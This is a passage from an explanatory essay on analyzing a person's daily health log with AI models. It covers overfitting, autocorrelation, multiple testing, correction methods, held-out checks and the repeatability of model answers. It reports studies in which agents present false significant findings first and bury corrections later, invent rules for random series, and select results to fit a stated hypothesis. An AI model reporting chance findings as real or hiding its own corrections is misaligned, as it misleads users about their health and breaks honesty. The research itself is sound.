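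The number of possible arrows grows with the square of the number of variables. Six variables have 36 possible arrows, including those from a variable to itself, and the 12 variables in the log have 144. The log has at most 59 pairs of consecutive days from which to estimate them. With so many quantities to fit, the model can easily *overfit*, matching chance patterns in these two months so closely that it predicts the next two poorly.

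Mansueto and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the feasibility of idiographic network models*, simulated data from known networks and checked how well the standard methods recovered them. Sensitivity, the share of real connections the methods found, was low at 75 and even 100 time points. The methods could recover a network's general structure but not all of its connections, and arrows from one day or moment to the next were especially hard to find. With 75 to 100 observations, they advise using about six variables. The example log has twice as many variables and fewer observations. A missing arrow in such a network is therefore weak evidence that two things are unrelated, and a language model shouldn't tell someone that coffee is unrelated to their sleep just because the network shows no link.

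Researchers often exceed these limits. Zhang and colleagues, in *Meeting the Bare Minimum*, reviewed published person-specific networks and found that many were large networks fitted to short series. The median network had nine variables. People often had far fewer usable observations than prompts, because each observation needs a valid one just before it. One patient with depression received 70 prompts over two weeks, but only 47 observations were usable for a network of seven variables. When Zhang and colleagues simulated data of that length from the published network, only 42% of the resulting networks predicted new data well enough to meet their standard. The published network had already gone through a procedure that removes weak connections to limit overfitting.

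The simplest remedy is to drop variables, as long as the choice doesn't depend on which arrows look interesting. *From person-specific networks to personalized psychiatry* recommends simulating data with the planned number of variables and observations to check whether the analysis can recover a known network. A model that can write code could do this before analyzing the log.

### Whether researchers and models choose a valid test

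Published N-of-1 studies are a poor guide to handling autocorrelation. Natesan Batley, McClure and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence and reporting standards in N-of-1 medical studies*, reviewed 115 articles from 2013 to 2022 and found that 83.8% did not include it in their analysis. One article that did report an autocorrelation gave it as 2, which is impossible. About a fifth of the articles relied on inspecting graphs, so not all of those that left out autocorrelation ran an invalid test. But just as many used paired *t*-tests, which assume independent differences. A language model that follows common practice may well ignore autocorrelation too.

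Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, examined whether models choose a valid statistical test without being told which one to use. Their benchmark, P-Bench, has 425 tasks based on published economics and biology papers and on medical statistics courses. In each task, a model receives a research question, a dataset and a description of the data. It must choose a method, run the analysis in the programming language R, report a *p*-value and decide whether the result is significant at the 5% level. Miao and colleagues got the correct answers by rerunning the original analyses, and experts checked them. The 222 hard tasks need more careful methods or contain deliberately flawed data.

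The looser score counts correct decisions. The stricter one also requires the *p*-value, converted to standard errors, to be within 0.5 of the reference. On that scale, the example's *p*-values of 0.006 and 0.07 are about 0.9 apart, so an answer that ignored autocorrelation would fail on both scores. The table gives averages over three attempts.

| Model | Easy: decision | Easy: decision and *p*-value | Hard: decision | Hard: decision and *p*-value |
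|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.4's 58% on the hard tasks is unimpressive because there are only two possible decisions, and guessing would be right about half the time if the two were evenly split. The stricter scores may slightly understate its performance, since more than one method can be defensible for the same data. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and stronger models have appeared since.

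Miao and colleagues trained a pair of small models, called Fisher-R1, to do better. They generated 8,642 practice tasks with known answers and had the models imitate successful analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which checked the assumptions of a test before choosing it. They then used reinforcement learning, mostly rewarding *p*-values close to the correct one. The larger version, built on Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B, made the right decision on 65.8% of hard tasks, up from 51.5%, but still failed the stricter standard on two thirds of them.

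The errors were mostly in judgment. In one run, the smaller Fisher-R1 failed 213 tasks by the stricter standard. In 78 of them it misjudged the statistical model or the study design, and in 65 it mishandled flawed data. Miao and colleagues found no case in which it made all the right choices and then miscalculated the *p*-value. When analyzing data on cancer mutations, GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme values but used a linear regression anyway and reported a link that those values had created. A model may therefore mention a warning sign in a pattern report without having acted on it.

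Some P-Bench tasks involve dependent data. One uses a trial of therapy for older people living alone in India, with 3,009 observations of 1,113 people, and the reference analysis accounts for the similarity between answers from the same person. But the trial measured each person only a few times, and none of the tasks that Miao and colleagues describe follows one person through a long series. Even a high score would therefore not show that a model can handle a daily log.

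Other tests use time-ordered data, though not from a person's diary. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) gave two downloadable models multiple-choice questions about trends, noise, anomalies and other features. The best setup, which let gpt-oss-120b see the raw numbers and run code, scored 78% on one set of questions and 66% on the other. The models often picked a suitable test and then misread its result.

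*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Chang Liu, 2026) used a task closer to an open request for patterns. Liu gave four models 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, most of them strongly autocorrelated, and asked whether a forecast could beat the historical average. In 110 datasets where returns were not predictable, the models answered yes in 16% to 44% of cases. A test that allowed for autocorrelation and the number of predictors gave a false positive in 8%.

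Three of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, then received one extra sentence telling them to say yes only if the result was significant at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried. Their false positive rates fell to between 0% and 3%, but they also missed more real signals. Opus's detection rate for the strongest signal fell from 74% to 45%, and Sol's from 59% to 6%. The models could evidently apply a stricter standard but did not do so without being told.

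The false positives probably came mainly from a lenient standard of evidence and the chance to search through several predictors, rather than from autocorrelation. The returns in the empty datasets were independent from month to month, and autocorrelation in only one of two columns has little effect on a test of their correlation. The 60-day log has 12 columns to search, and many of them will also be autocorrelated.

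## Allowing for the number of patterns searched

Asking a model to "find patterns in my data" means asking it to run many tests. The 12 columns in the 60-day log form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs to compare on the same day. The usual 5% threshold flags one unrelated pair in 20 as significant. A log of 12 unrelated columns would therefore contain about 3.3 "significant" correlations on average, and about 97% of such logs would contain at least one. If every column had an autocorrelation of 0.6, the ordinary test would flag 18% of unrelated pairs, or about 12 of the 66.

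The *p*-value of 0.006 for time outdoors and mood would be right if that pair had been chosen in advance, but the model looked at all 66 pairs and reported one that stood out. In a log of 60 days where the columns are unrelated and each day is independent of the others, the strongest of the 66 correlations is typically about 0.33, and about a third of such logs contain one of 0.35 or more. If the columns instead have an autocorrelation of 0.6, nearly all logs contain a correlation that strong.

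### How a search grows

A model may also check whether one column predicts another a few days later. Order matters, because coffee before a bad night is a different pattern from a bad night before coffee. With 12 columns, each delay therefore adds 12 × 11 = 132 tests. The model may then repeat all the tests for weekdays and weekends separately.

| What the model compares | Tests | Expected false positives at 5% | Bonferroni threshold |
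|---|---|---|---|
| Same-day pairs | 66 | 3.3 | 0.0008 |
| The same, plus delays of one to three days | 462 | 23 | 0.0001 |
| The same, on all days, weekdays and weekends | 1,386 | 69 | 0.00004 |

(The last column uses a correction explained below.) Many of these tests overlap, so false positives tend to cluster. A chance link between screen time and headaches may appear in the same-day test, the next-day test and the weekday test. Listing all three results as supporting evidence counts the same coincidence three times.

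Trying different cut-offs enlarges the search further. A model that reports "your mood is better when you spend over 45 minutes outdoors" may have tried 30, 45, 60 and 90 minutes and picked the cut-off with the largest difference. This can raise the false positive rate for a single pair of variables several-fold, and the reader can't tell from the sentence that other cut-offs were tried.

Choices about how to analyze the data also add to the size of a search. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. One had to show that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to show no link. Both had to use defensible methods, but they could decide whom to include, what to adjust for and how to score depression. The agent looking for a link found a tiny one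 with a *p*-value of 0.0006, which would survive a correction for 66 tests. The other agent got a *p*-value of 0.855. This was a single demonstration with agents told what to find, but it shows that the number of columns in a dataset may reveal little about the size of the search.

### Searches that leave no list

A model can search for patterns even if it runs only one test. Suppose it plots the log, notices a cheerful week with long afternoons outside, and tests time outdoors against mood. If the log had shown a gloomy week of late nights, it might have tested bedtime instead. Because the choice of test depended on the data, the *p*-value is too small, even though the model has left no other results out of its report. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

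Asking the model how many tests it ran therefore helps only partly. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) had GPT-6.1-Sol write and run its own analyses of data from a well-known study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs. The model counted 26 tests and applied a standard correction, which raised its *p*-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When it was rerun on random samples of the same restaurants, it reported between 6 and 194 tests, and the reruns settled on 129 different analyses in all. A valid correction would have to cover every analysis the model might have reported on some version of the data. The 26 tests it counted were too few for that, although correcting for them was enough to make the result no longer statistically significant.

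If a person asks about time outdoors and mood before anyone looks at the log, that is one test, and the *p*-value of 0.006 needs no correction for the other 65 pairs. A pattern report should distinguish findings that answer a question the person asked from those that came from a search.

### Two ways to correct the threshold

When the list of tests is known, the simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 66 pairs, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0008. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, regardless of how the tests are related. Equivalently, one can keep the 0.05 threshold and multiply each *p*-value by 66, which turns 0.006 into 0.40. With 60 independent days, a correlation must reach about 0.42 to pass, so 0.35 fails. With 28 effective days, it must reach about 0.60.

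With 60 independent days, the correction cuts the chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.35 from 79% to about 26%. Raising it back to 79% would take about 135 independent days.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* has a more modest aim. It tolerates some false positives but limits their expected share among the patterns reported, usually to 5% or 10%. The analyst sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th one with

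$$\frac{k}{m} \times 0.05,$$

where *m* is the number of tests. The analyst then finds the largest *k* whose *p*-value is at or below its threshold, and reports that pair and every pair above it. Suppose these are the five strongest correlations in the log:

| Rank | Pair | *r* | *p*-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steps and minutes of exercise | 0.62 | below 0.0001 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | Resting heart rate and heart-rate variability | −0.50 | 0.00005 | 0.0015 |
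| 3 | Bedtime and hours of sleep | −0.44 | 0.0004 | 0.0023 |
| 4 | Alcoholic drinks and heart-rate variability | −0.38 | 0.0027 | 0.0030 |
| 5 | Minutes outdoors and evening mood | 0.35 | 0.0061 | 0.0038 |

If none of the other 61 pairs meets its threshold either, the procedure reports the top four. Bonferroni would keep only three, because the link between drinks and heart-rate variability has a *p*-value above its cutoff of 0.0008. Neither method would report the link between time outdoors and mood.

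The three strongest pairs are also the least surprising. Exercise involves steps, and people who go to bed late tend to sleep less. Such pairs can distort the Benjamini–Hochberg result because each one that passes loosens the threshold for the next. If eight obvious pairs ranked above time outdoors and mood, that pair's threshold would be 0.0068 and the same correlation would pass. Leaving out pairs that are bound to be related, before looking at any results, avoids this. The procedure's guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or depend on each other only in certain ways, and correlations that share columns may not meet that assumption exactly.

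Neither method fixes *p*-values that were already wrong. If both columns have an autocorrelation of 0.6, the *p*-value for time outdoors and mood is 0.07 before any correction for searching. A pattern that isn't significant after correction may still be real. A fair report could say that this was one of 66 pairs examined and that a link this strong would appear by chance in about a third of logs this size, or in more if the days are dependent.

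### Why the patterns that pass look too strong

Searching also exaggerates the size of real patterns. Suppose the true correlation between time outdoors and mood is 0.15. Correlations measured over 60 independent days will mostly fall between −0.1 and 0.4, but only those of at least 0.25 in either direction are significant at the 5% level. Only about a fifth of logs will reach that threshold, and their average correlation will be about 0.32, more than twice the true value. A report that mentions only significant findings will leave out the weaker correlations in the other four fifths.

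A stricter threshold makes this worse. With the Bonferroni correction, only about 1% of logs would pass, and their average correlation would be about 0.46. With 28 effective days and the ordinary 5% threshold, about 12% would pass, with an average correlation of about 0.45.

So even if the link in the example is real, 0.35 is probably too high. The size of the overestimate depends on the true correlation, which nobody knows. The confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.55 doesn't correct for this, because its 95% guarantee applies only to a pair chosen in advance. Someone who decides to spend an extra hour outside each day because of this correlation should expect a weaker link than the one reported.

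### Checking on held-out days

Testing a pattern on held-out days makes it unnecessary to count the tests in the search, so it works even when there is no list of the patterns tried. The held-out days played no part in choosing the pattern, so an ordinary test on them is valid and the search cannot have exaggerated the new correlation.

AI-run analyses provide some evidence for this. Gunsilius and colleagues took analysis programs that an agent had chosen after exploring its data and ran them unchanged on fresh simulated datasets with no real effect. The programs gave false positives 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

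The drawback of splitting a 60-day log is that each half contains little data. Suppose the model searches the first 30 days at the 5% level and the analyst checks its finding on the last 30. If the true correlation is 0.35 and the days are independent, the link has about a 49% chance of passing in each half and about a 24% chance of passing in both, which is no better than the 26% for Bonferroni on the whole log. If the search turns up several candidates, the check must also correct for their number, although correcting for four tests reduces the chance of detecting a real link far less than correcting for 66.

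The held-out days should form one block at the end of the log, since a day picked from the middle resembles its neighbors in the searched part. Leaving a gap of a few days between the two parts reduces the remaining similarity. But if both columns drift upward for two months, they'll be correlated in both parts, and the check will confirm a false link. It's also safest to write the pattern down before uploading the held-out days, because once a model has been given the whole file, nobody can be sure which days influenced its choice.

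Anyone who keeps logging can use all of the first 60 days to find a pattern and the next 60 to check it. A true correlation of 0.35 would pass this check about 79% of the time, and one of 0.15 about 20% of the time. However, the person will have read the report before making the new ratings, which may bias those ratings in a way that doesn't affect days held out from the original data.

### What models report when there is nothing to find

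A cautious model could make some of these checks unnecessary by saying it found no convincing pattern. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this when given lists of numbers. The title refers to Francis Bacon's 1620 claim that people tend to see more order in the world than it contains.

Five models each received the first five numbers of 724 series. Of these, 262 followed a simple rule, such as adding the same amount each time. Another 262 followed such a rule but had one number off by 1. The remaining 200 were random, and in half of those each number was larger than the last. The prompt was to explain "the regularity" in one sentence. OpenAI's o3 then judged all 3,620 answers. It accepted any explanation that fitted the numbers, even if it was not the rule that had produced them. For series without a clean rule, it also accepted the answer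 that the series was random.

Every model explained all 81 series with constant steps. The table shows their results on the 100 fully random series, with the original prompt and with a version that also told the model it could call the series random if it found no significant regularity.

| Model | Acceptable answers, original prompt | Acceptable answers, "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% |
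| o3 | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |

Most of the unacceptable answers asserted a rule that the numbers contradicted. Some answers from o3 and o4-mini invoked atomic numbers, tarot cards or telephone codes. But the original prompt implies that there is a regularity to explain, so a model that supplies one is partly following instructions. Adding one sentence to the prompt fixed most of the problem for four of the five models. People who ask a health assistant "what patterns do you see?" also assume that there are patterns to find, and could add a similar sentence.

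The near-regular series may be a better guide to personal data, where a pattern usually fits most days and misses a few. One began 3, −6, 11, −24, 48, with 11 where the rule required 12. Under the original prompt, acceptable answers on these series averaged between 34% and 42%, depending on the kind of rule. o3 and o4-mini did worse on these series than on the random ones, even when "random" was an option.

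This experiment has several limitations. Five numbers are too few for any statistical test, and a complicated enough formula will fit any five. The judge, o3, was also one of the models tested. It rejected 48 of its own 100 explanations for the random series, which Ishikawa and colleagues take as a sign that o3 gave answers it could recognize as wrong. However, the judging prompt revealed how each series had been made, so o3 had more information when judging than when answering. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

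*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people, using 100 volunteers for each task. One task described two events that might or might not be connected, such as a surge in a coworker's emails and a decision about a promotion, and asked for a rating from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37. GPT-5.2, the newest model, gave 6.24. It lowered its rating to 2.55 when the order of events was evidence against a connection, so it could use evidence but leaned toward a connection when the evidence was ambiguous. Asking models to reason step by step narrowed the gap with people but did not close it.

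Another of their tasks is harder to interpret. Participants read 26 statements about one group and 13 about another, with the same proportion describing good behavior, and then chose a teammate. People chose the smaller group 46% of the time, while the models chose it 15% of the time. Mai and colleagues treat a strong preference for the larger group as an illusion, but a cautious person might reasonably prefer the group they had read more about.

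Gunsilius and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to a current assistant exploring a data file. They simulated 100 trials of an invented employment program that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and distress, measured twice. In the prompt, they asked the agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" and invited it to compare outcomes, dates and groups of participants. They also asked it to discuss how exploratory the finding was.

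| Model | Lead finding significant at 5% | Tests it reported running (median) | Applied its own correction | Gave no concrete reason for doubt in its opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 100% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 96% | 35% |

The last three columns cover only the reports with a significant lead finding, and all of these findings were false. Like the number-series prompt, this one presupposes a finding, so the first column alone is weak evidence about honesty. A report that presents the best candidate first, with an explanation that it is probably chance, does what the user asked. More than half of these reports from Sonnet and Opus, 18% of Sol's and 1% of Luna's had a statement in the opening that the finding failed, for instance because it did not survive correction.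 Nearly all the reports from Sol, Sonnet and Opus contained a correction somewhere, but the corrected *p*-value appeared in the opening of only a quarter of Sol's reports and a tenth or fewer of the others'. Someone who read only the first paragraph would often believe in an effect that was withdrawn later in the report.

Behavior also depended on the task. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked Sonnet for the "most statistically compelling finding" in the fast-food data, it usually declined. In one run it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". But the same model led with a significant false finding in 74 of the 100 simulated trials. In the investment-return tests described earlier, one sentence about allowing for everything tried nearly eliminated false positives but also hid many real signals. A user can reasonably add such a sentence, but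 it doesn't replace new data.

### Replaying the model's own selection

Because an AI agent can start afresh as often as anyone likes, its habit of choosing favorable results is measurable. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct its *p*-value without a list of tests. They save the agent's chosen analysis as a program and run it on many random samples of the original data. They sort the samples by whether the analysis looks at least as convincing as it did originally, then rerun the agent from the beginning on some samples of each kind and count how often it picks the same analysis again. The corrected value is

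$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1 + (1-p)\,a_0},$$

where *a*<sub>1</sub> is the share of reruns that repeat the choice when the result looks at least as good as the original, and *a*<sub>0</sub> is the share that repeat it when the result looks worse. If the two shares are equal, the agent's choice did not depend on the result and *p* stays the same. Suppose a model always reported time outdoors and mood when the *p*-value was 0.006 or less, and did so a tenth of the time otherwise. The corrected value would be about 0.06.

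On the fast-food data, GPT-6-Luna repeated its original choice in 12.6% of the favorable samples and 7.2% of the others, so its *p*-value rose from 0.025 to 0.043. On the simulated trials, the replay method cut Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%. It also missed more real effects, detecting 49.5% in trials where a test fixed in advance would detect 79%.

This method is promising for research teams but a poor fit for one person's diary. It needs independent units, such as people or restaurants, and Gunsilius and colleagues leave time series for later work. Most of their samples were about a tenth the size of the original data, which would be six days of the 60-day log. The result above took 640 reruns of the agent for each simulated dataset. With open-ended requests, the agent may also never make the same choice twice. In 19 of 99 simulated trials, no rerun repeated the original analysis,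 so there was no data for estimating the correction. A company that makes a health assistant could run the agent that many times, but it would still need a version of the method that works when days depend on one another.

### Registering the analysis for a future model

*Preregistration* means publishing a plan of analysis before the data exist, so that the results can't influence the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) adapts it to studies in which a language model produces the data by labeling text. In these studies, a researcher can reword the prompt until the labels support the desired conclusion. Under the proposed protocol, the researcher chooses the prompt and analysis using current models, registers them with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the study on the first qualifying model released afterward.

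In one test, Thomas and colleagues had models read 100 pairs of consecutive days from food diaries and judge which day had fewer calories. Neither day was actually lower more often, so a method that picked the second day at least 53% of the time counted as producing a false result. Across 20 models and 11 ways of asking, this happened 44 times, and in 32 of those cases the same way of asking failed on the next model. A test on old peer reviews gave a similar rate, 17 of 23. In an experiment they registered in March 2026, only one of the seven methods that had misled the previous model misled the next. The median wait for a new model was about 10 days.

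The 53% bar is low. Random guessing on 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time, so many small fluctuations cross it as well as deliberate manipulation. In the diary task, 24% of all 184 usable combinations of model and method crossed the bar. Among methods that had just crossed it on one model, 27% crossed it again on the next. Success on an old model therefore gave a method almost no advantage on a new one, as the protocol requires, but a prompt that biased models strongly might succeed again more often.

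The protocol could help an individual with free text. Someone who wants a model to mark which journal entries sound anxious could fix the instructions now and use the next model's labels. It would not help with the link between time outdoors and mood, because any new model that reads the same 60 days correctly will calculate the same 0.35. Ordinary preregistration suits that case better, and a dated note is enough. Before the next 60 days begin, the person writes down the two columns, the expected direction, the test and the date to run it. If they left any of these open, they could search again, this time through different ways of confirming the pattern.

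## Checking whether a second analysis gives the same answer

Someone with one pattern report from a 60-day log can get a second answer in three ways: give the log to a different analyst, ask the same model again, or record another two months and analyze those. A different analyst may make different choices, which shows how much the answer depends on them. Asking the same model again shows how much its answers vary by chance. Both of these checks reuse the same 60 days, so if time outdoors and mood rose together by coincidence, every competent analyst will find that pattern, and only data from new days can show that it was a coincidence.

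### Twelve expert teams and one patient

In *Time to get personal?*, Bastiaansen, Kunkels and colleagues (2020) gave 12 research teams experience sampling data from a 25-year-old man with depression and an anxiety disorder, and asked which symptoms his clinician should target. For 30 days before therapy, he rated 23 feelings and behaviors, such as worry, fatigue and avoiding people, from 0 to 100 four times a day. He also answered three questions about each night's sleep. The record had 122 time points, nine of them missing. Every team had published research that used such data or developed methods for it, and eight teams included someone who had worked with patients with depression or anxiety.

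No two teams gave the same recommendation. One team chose no targets, and the others chose between 2 and 16. The most common choices were irritability, restlessness and worry, but only seven teams chose each one. Ten of the 12 teams still rated the usefulness of their targets to the clinician at 5 or more on a seven-point scale. The teams were less sure that others would choose the same targets, with a median rating of 4.

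Bastiaansen and colleagues could not isolate the effect of any single choice, but the teams' reports show where their analyses differed. Nine teams grouped the survey items before at least one analysis, and no two produced the same groups. Two teams got different results even though both used principal component analysis to group items that rose and fell together, then fitted a vector autoregressive model. One found three groups and no significant links between them over time, so it used average ratings instead and recommended nine items. The other found five groups and some significant links, and recommended one group of four items, three of which were also on the first team's list.

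The teams also disagreed about what makes a symptom worth treating. Some looked for symptoms that predicted other symptoms a few hours later, while others chose the most severe ones or those that tended to persist. One team noticed that its method of filling gaps worked poorly near the end of the month, where many values were missing, and its results changed when it dropped that part of the record. The team that recommended nothing had tested whether poor sleep triggered low mood, found little evidence and judged the data too weak. Its caution looks reasonable, because a network of all 23 items has 529 possible arrows and the man completed only 113 surveys.

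Part of the disagreement arose because the question was broad enough for teams to answer different versions of it. A narrower question helps, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of this and nine did not. "What patterns are in my data?" is at least as broad as the question about treatment. Two analysts who list different patterns may not disagree about any of them, so a useful comparison requires asking both about the same pair of columns.

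### Asking the same model again

In a January 2026 Washington Post column, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, Geoffrey Fowler, whose watch data ChatGPT had misread, also described testing whether it would repeat its own answers. ChatGPT Health first gave his heart health an F, then a D after he connected his medical records and reworded the question slightly. The new records could explain that change, but when he kept repeating the question, the grade moved between F and B. ChatGPT did not always retain his age and gender or use his recent blood tests. Claude gave him a C, and its grades ranged from C to B− when he repeated the request.

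OpenAI told Fowler that it could not reproduce the wide swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently in each conversation, and that it was working to make answers more stable. Anthropic said that chatbot outputs inherently vary. The version released in July runs on newer models, but OpenAI gave no figure for repeatability in its announcement. Nobody appears to have published a retest of Fowler's question, so the grades he received are weak evidence about the current version.

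A letter grade is prone to this kind of variation because it has no agreed definition. Fixed calculations such as those in AskWearables can keep the underlying figures constant, but the grade still depends on how much weight the model gives each one. Claude's steadier grades were not necessarily more accurate. Fowler's doctor considered his heart attack risk very low, and the cardiologist Eric Topol questioned some of the analysis behind Claude's C.

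In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents a better-defined task. The agents tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that human teams had already analyzed. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each started afresh 20 times, choosing their own methods and writing a conclusion each time. The agents' estimates were broadly similar to the human teams' estimates, and most of the agents' confidence intervals included zero.

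Alizadeh and colleagues then changed the prompt. In one version, they told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduced support. In another, they told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex runs supporting the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
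| States a belief in the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Asks for the results that best fit it | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The instruction to select results changed Claude Code's conclusions far more than its estimates. The share of its estimates that significantly favored the hypothesis rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be chance. Many of its runs had no stated rule for deciding whether the evidence was strong enough. Of these, at least ten of 12 concluded that the evidence supported the hypothesis under the selective prompt, compared with only two of nine under the neutral prompt.

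Claude Code was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it favors a hypothesis without being asked to. The study also covers only one question, and 20 runs per prompt are too few to rule out a modest effect of the stated belief. Bertran and colleagues found a similar contrast in about 5,000 runs of four models from 2025, on three datasets. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference, while encouraging the model to search for support made a large one, even among analyses that an AI auditor had accepted as valid.

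For someone with a daily log, "I think getting outside helps me" is probably less risky to write than "find the evidence that getting outside helps me". It is safer still to ask whether the two columns are related and to state in advance what result would count as a "no".

### Why agreement can come from a shared habit

If ten runs give different answers, the person has good reason to distrust any one of them, but the model may also have made the same questionable choice in ten runs that agree. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude Code agents study ten years of trading in an American stock fund. All of them fitted a straight-line trend by ordinary regression. None tried a method based on relative changes, which 58% of human teams had used in an earlier study of similar questions. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice.

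The agents' choices also depended on the model. Of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87% measured market efficiency with autocorrelation, while every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used the variance ratio. Someone who ran only Opus would have seen complete agreement on the measure. The choice of measure can reverse the answer. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year.

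Agents can also agree because they copy. When Gao and Xiao showed them the five top-rated reports, the estimates became much more alike on several questions. But on trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, with no analytical reason to do so. A second request in the same chat is therefore a poor check, because the first answer is part of the model's input. A new chat may not be fully separate either. OpenAI says ChatGPT can create memories from health conversations unless users turn memory off.

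The same thing could happen with the 60-day log. If both columns have an autocorrelation of 0.6 and every run ignores it, all ten will report a *p*-value of 0.006 when the corrected value is 0.07. More generally, if *k* estimates are equally accurate and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With ρ = 0.5, ten runs are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth fewer than two.

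Results on exam questions give some idea of how strongly models' errors overlap. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined sets of 50 answers that one model gave to the same hard science question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, though agreement still weakly predicted accuracy overall. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 found similar overconfidence.

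Repeating the analysis with another company's model is a limited check, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the overlap, because every model can pick the same plausible wrong option, whereas an open analysis can go wrong in more ways.

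### Another stretch of the same life

New data can show whether a pattern lasts. Psychologists have studied this by estimating a separate network for each person in each period and comparing that person's networks. Van der Tuin, Hoekstra and colleagues (2023), in *Relating stability of individual dynamical networks to change in psychopathology*, followed 66 young adults at increased risk of psychosis, who kept a daily diary for 90 days and did so again a year later. The networks had six variables: irritation, stress, depression, psychosis, anxiety and confidence. The analysis focused on links within the same day.

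Their method, the Individual Network Invariance Test, fits two models to each person's data. One lets the links differ between periods, and the other forces them to be equal. The test then compares the models by the Akaike information criterion,

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where *k* is now the number of quantities the model estimates and *L* measures how well it fits. The lower score wins. Letting the links differ always improves the fit, but it adds quantities to estimate, so the improvement has to outweigh the penalty. For 51 of the 66 people, the model with equal links won, and van der Tuin and colleagues classed their networks as stable.

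"Stable" is a weaker result than it sounds, because the test is biased toward finding no difference and needs roughly 90 to 100 time points to detect one. Suppose we make the same comparison for a single correlation, between time outdoors and mood, which is 0.35 in the first of two 60-day periods. If the days are independent, the correlation in the second period would have to fall below about 0.10 or rise above about 0.56 before the criterion favored separate values. If dependence between days leaves each period with only as much information as 28 independent days, even a correlation of zero would count as unchanged.

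The individual links were less consistent. After van der Tuin and colleagues removed the non-significant links, the 66 networks from the first period had 318 links. Their counts imply that 167 of these, or 53%, reappeared in the same person's second network. If each first network were matched with a randomly chosen participant's second network, about 46% of the links would reappear. Much of the overlap therefore came from links that most people had, especially the one between depression and confidence. A link can disappear because it narrowly misses significance, so these changes do not prove that people's symptoms had started to interact differently.

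*From person-specific networks to personalized psychiatry* proposes minimum standards for calling a network stable. Across comparable periods, at least 80% of the key links chosen in advance should keep the same sign, or summary figures should have an *intraclass correlation* of at least 0.60, which measures how closely repeated values match compared with how much the values differ overall. A claim that someone has changed should rest on a difference that exceeds the statistical uncertainty and either persists in the next period or matches a condition named in advance. The article calls these thresholds "pragmatic floors", and nobody has yet calibrated them on data.

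The 80% rule is easier to pass by chance when there are fewer links. If signs were random, ten independent links would pass about 5% of the time, five would pass 19% of the time, and a single link would pass half the time. Finding a positive correlation between time outdoors and mood a second time would therefore be weak evidence for that link. The periods must also be comparable. A link found in spring might disappear in winter because the person now spends their time outdoors waiting for buses instead of walking in the park.

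### Repeating the analysis of the example log

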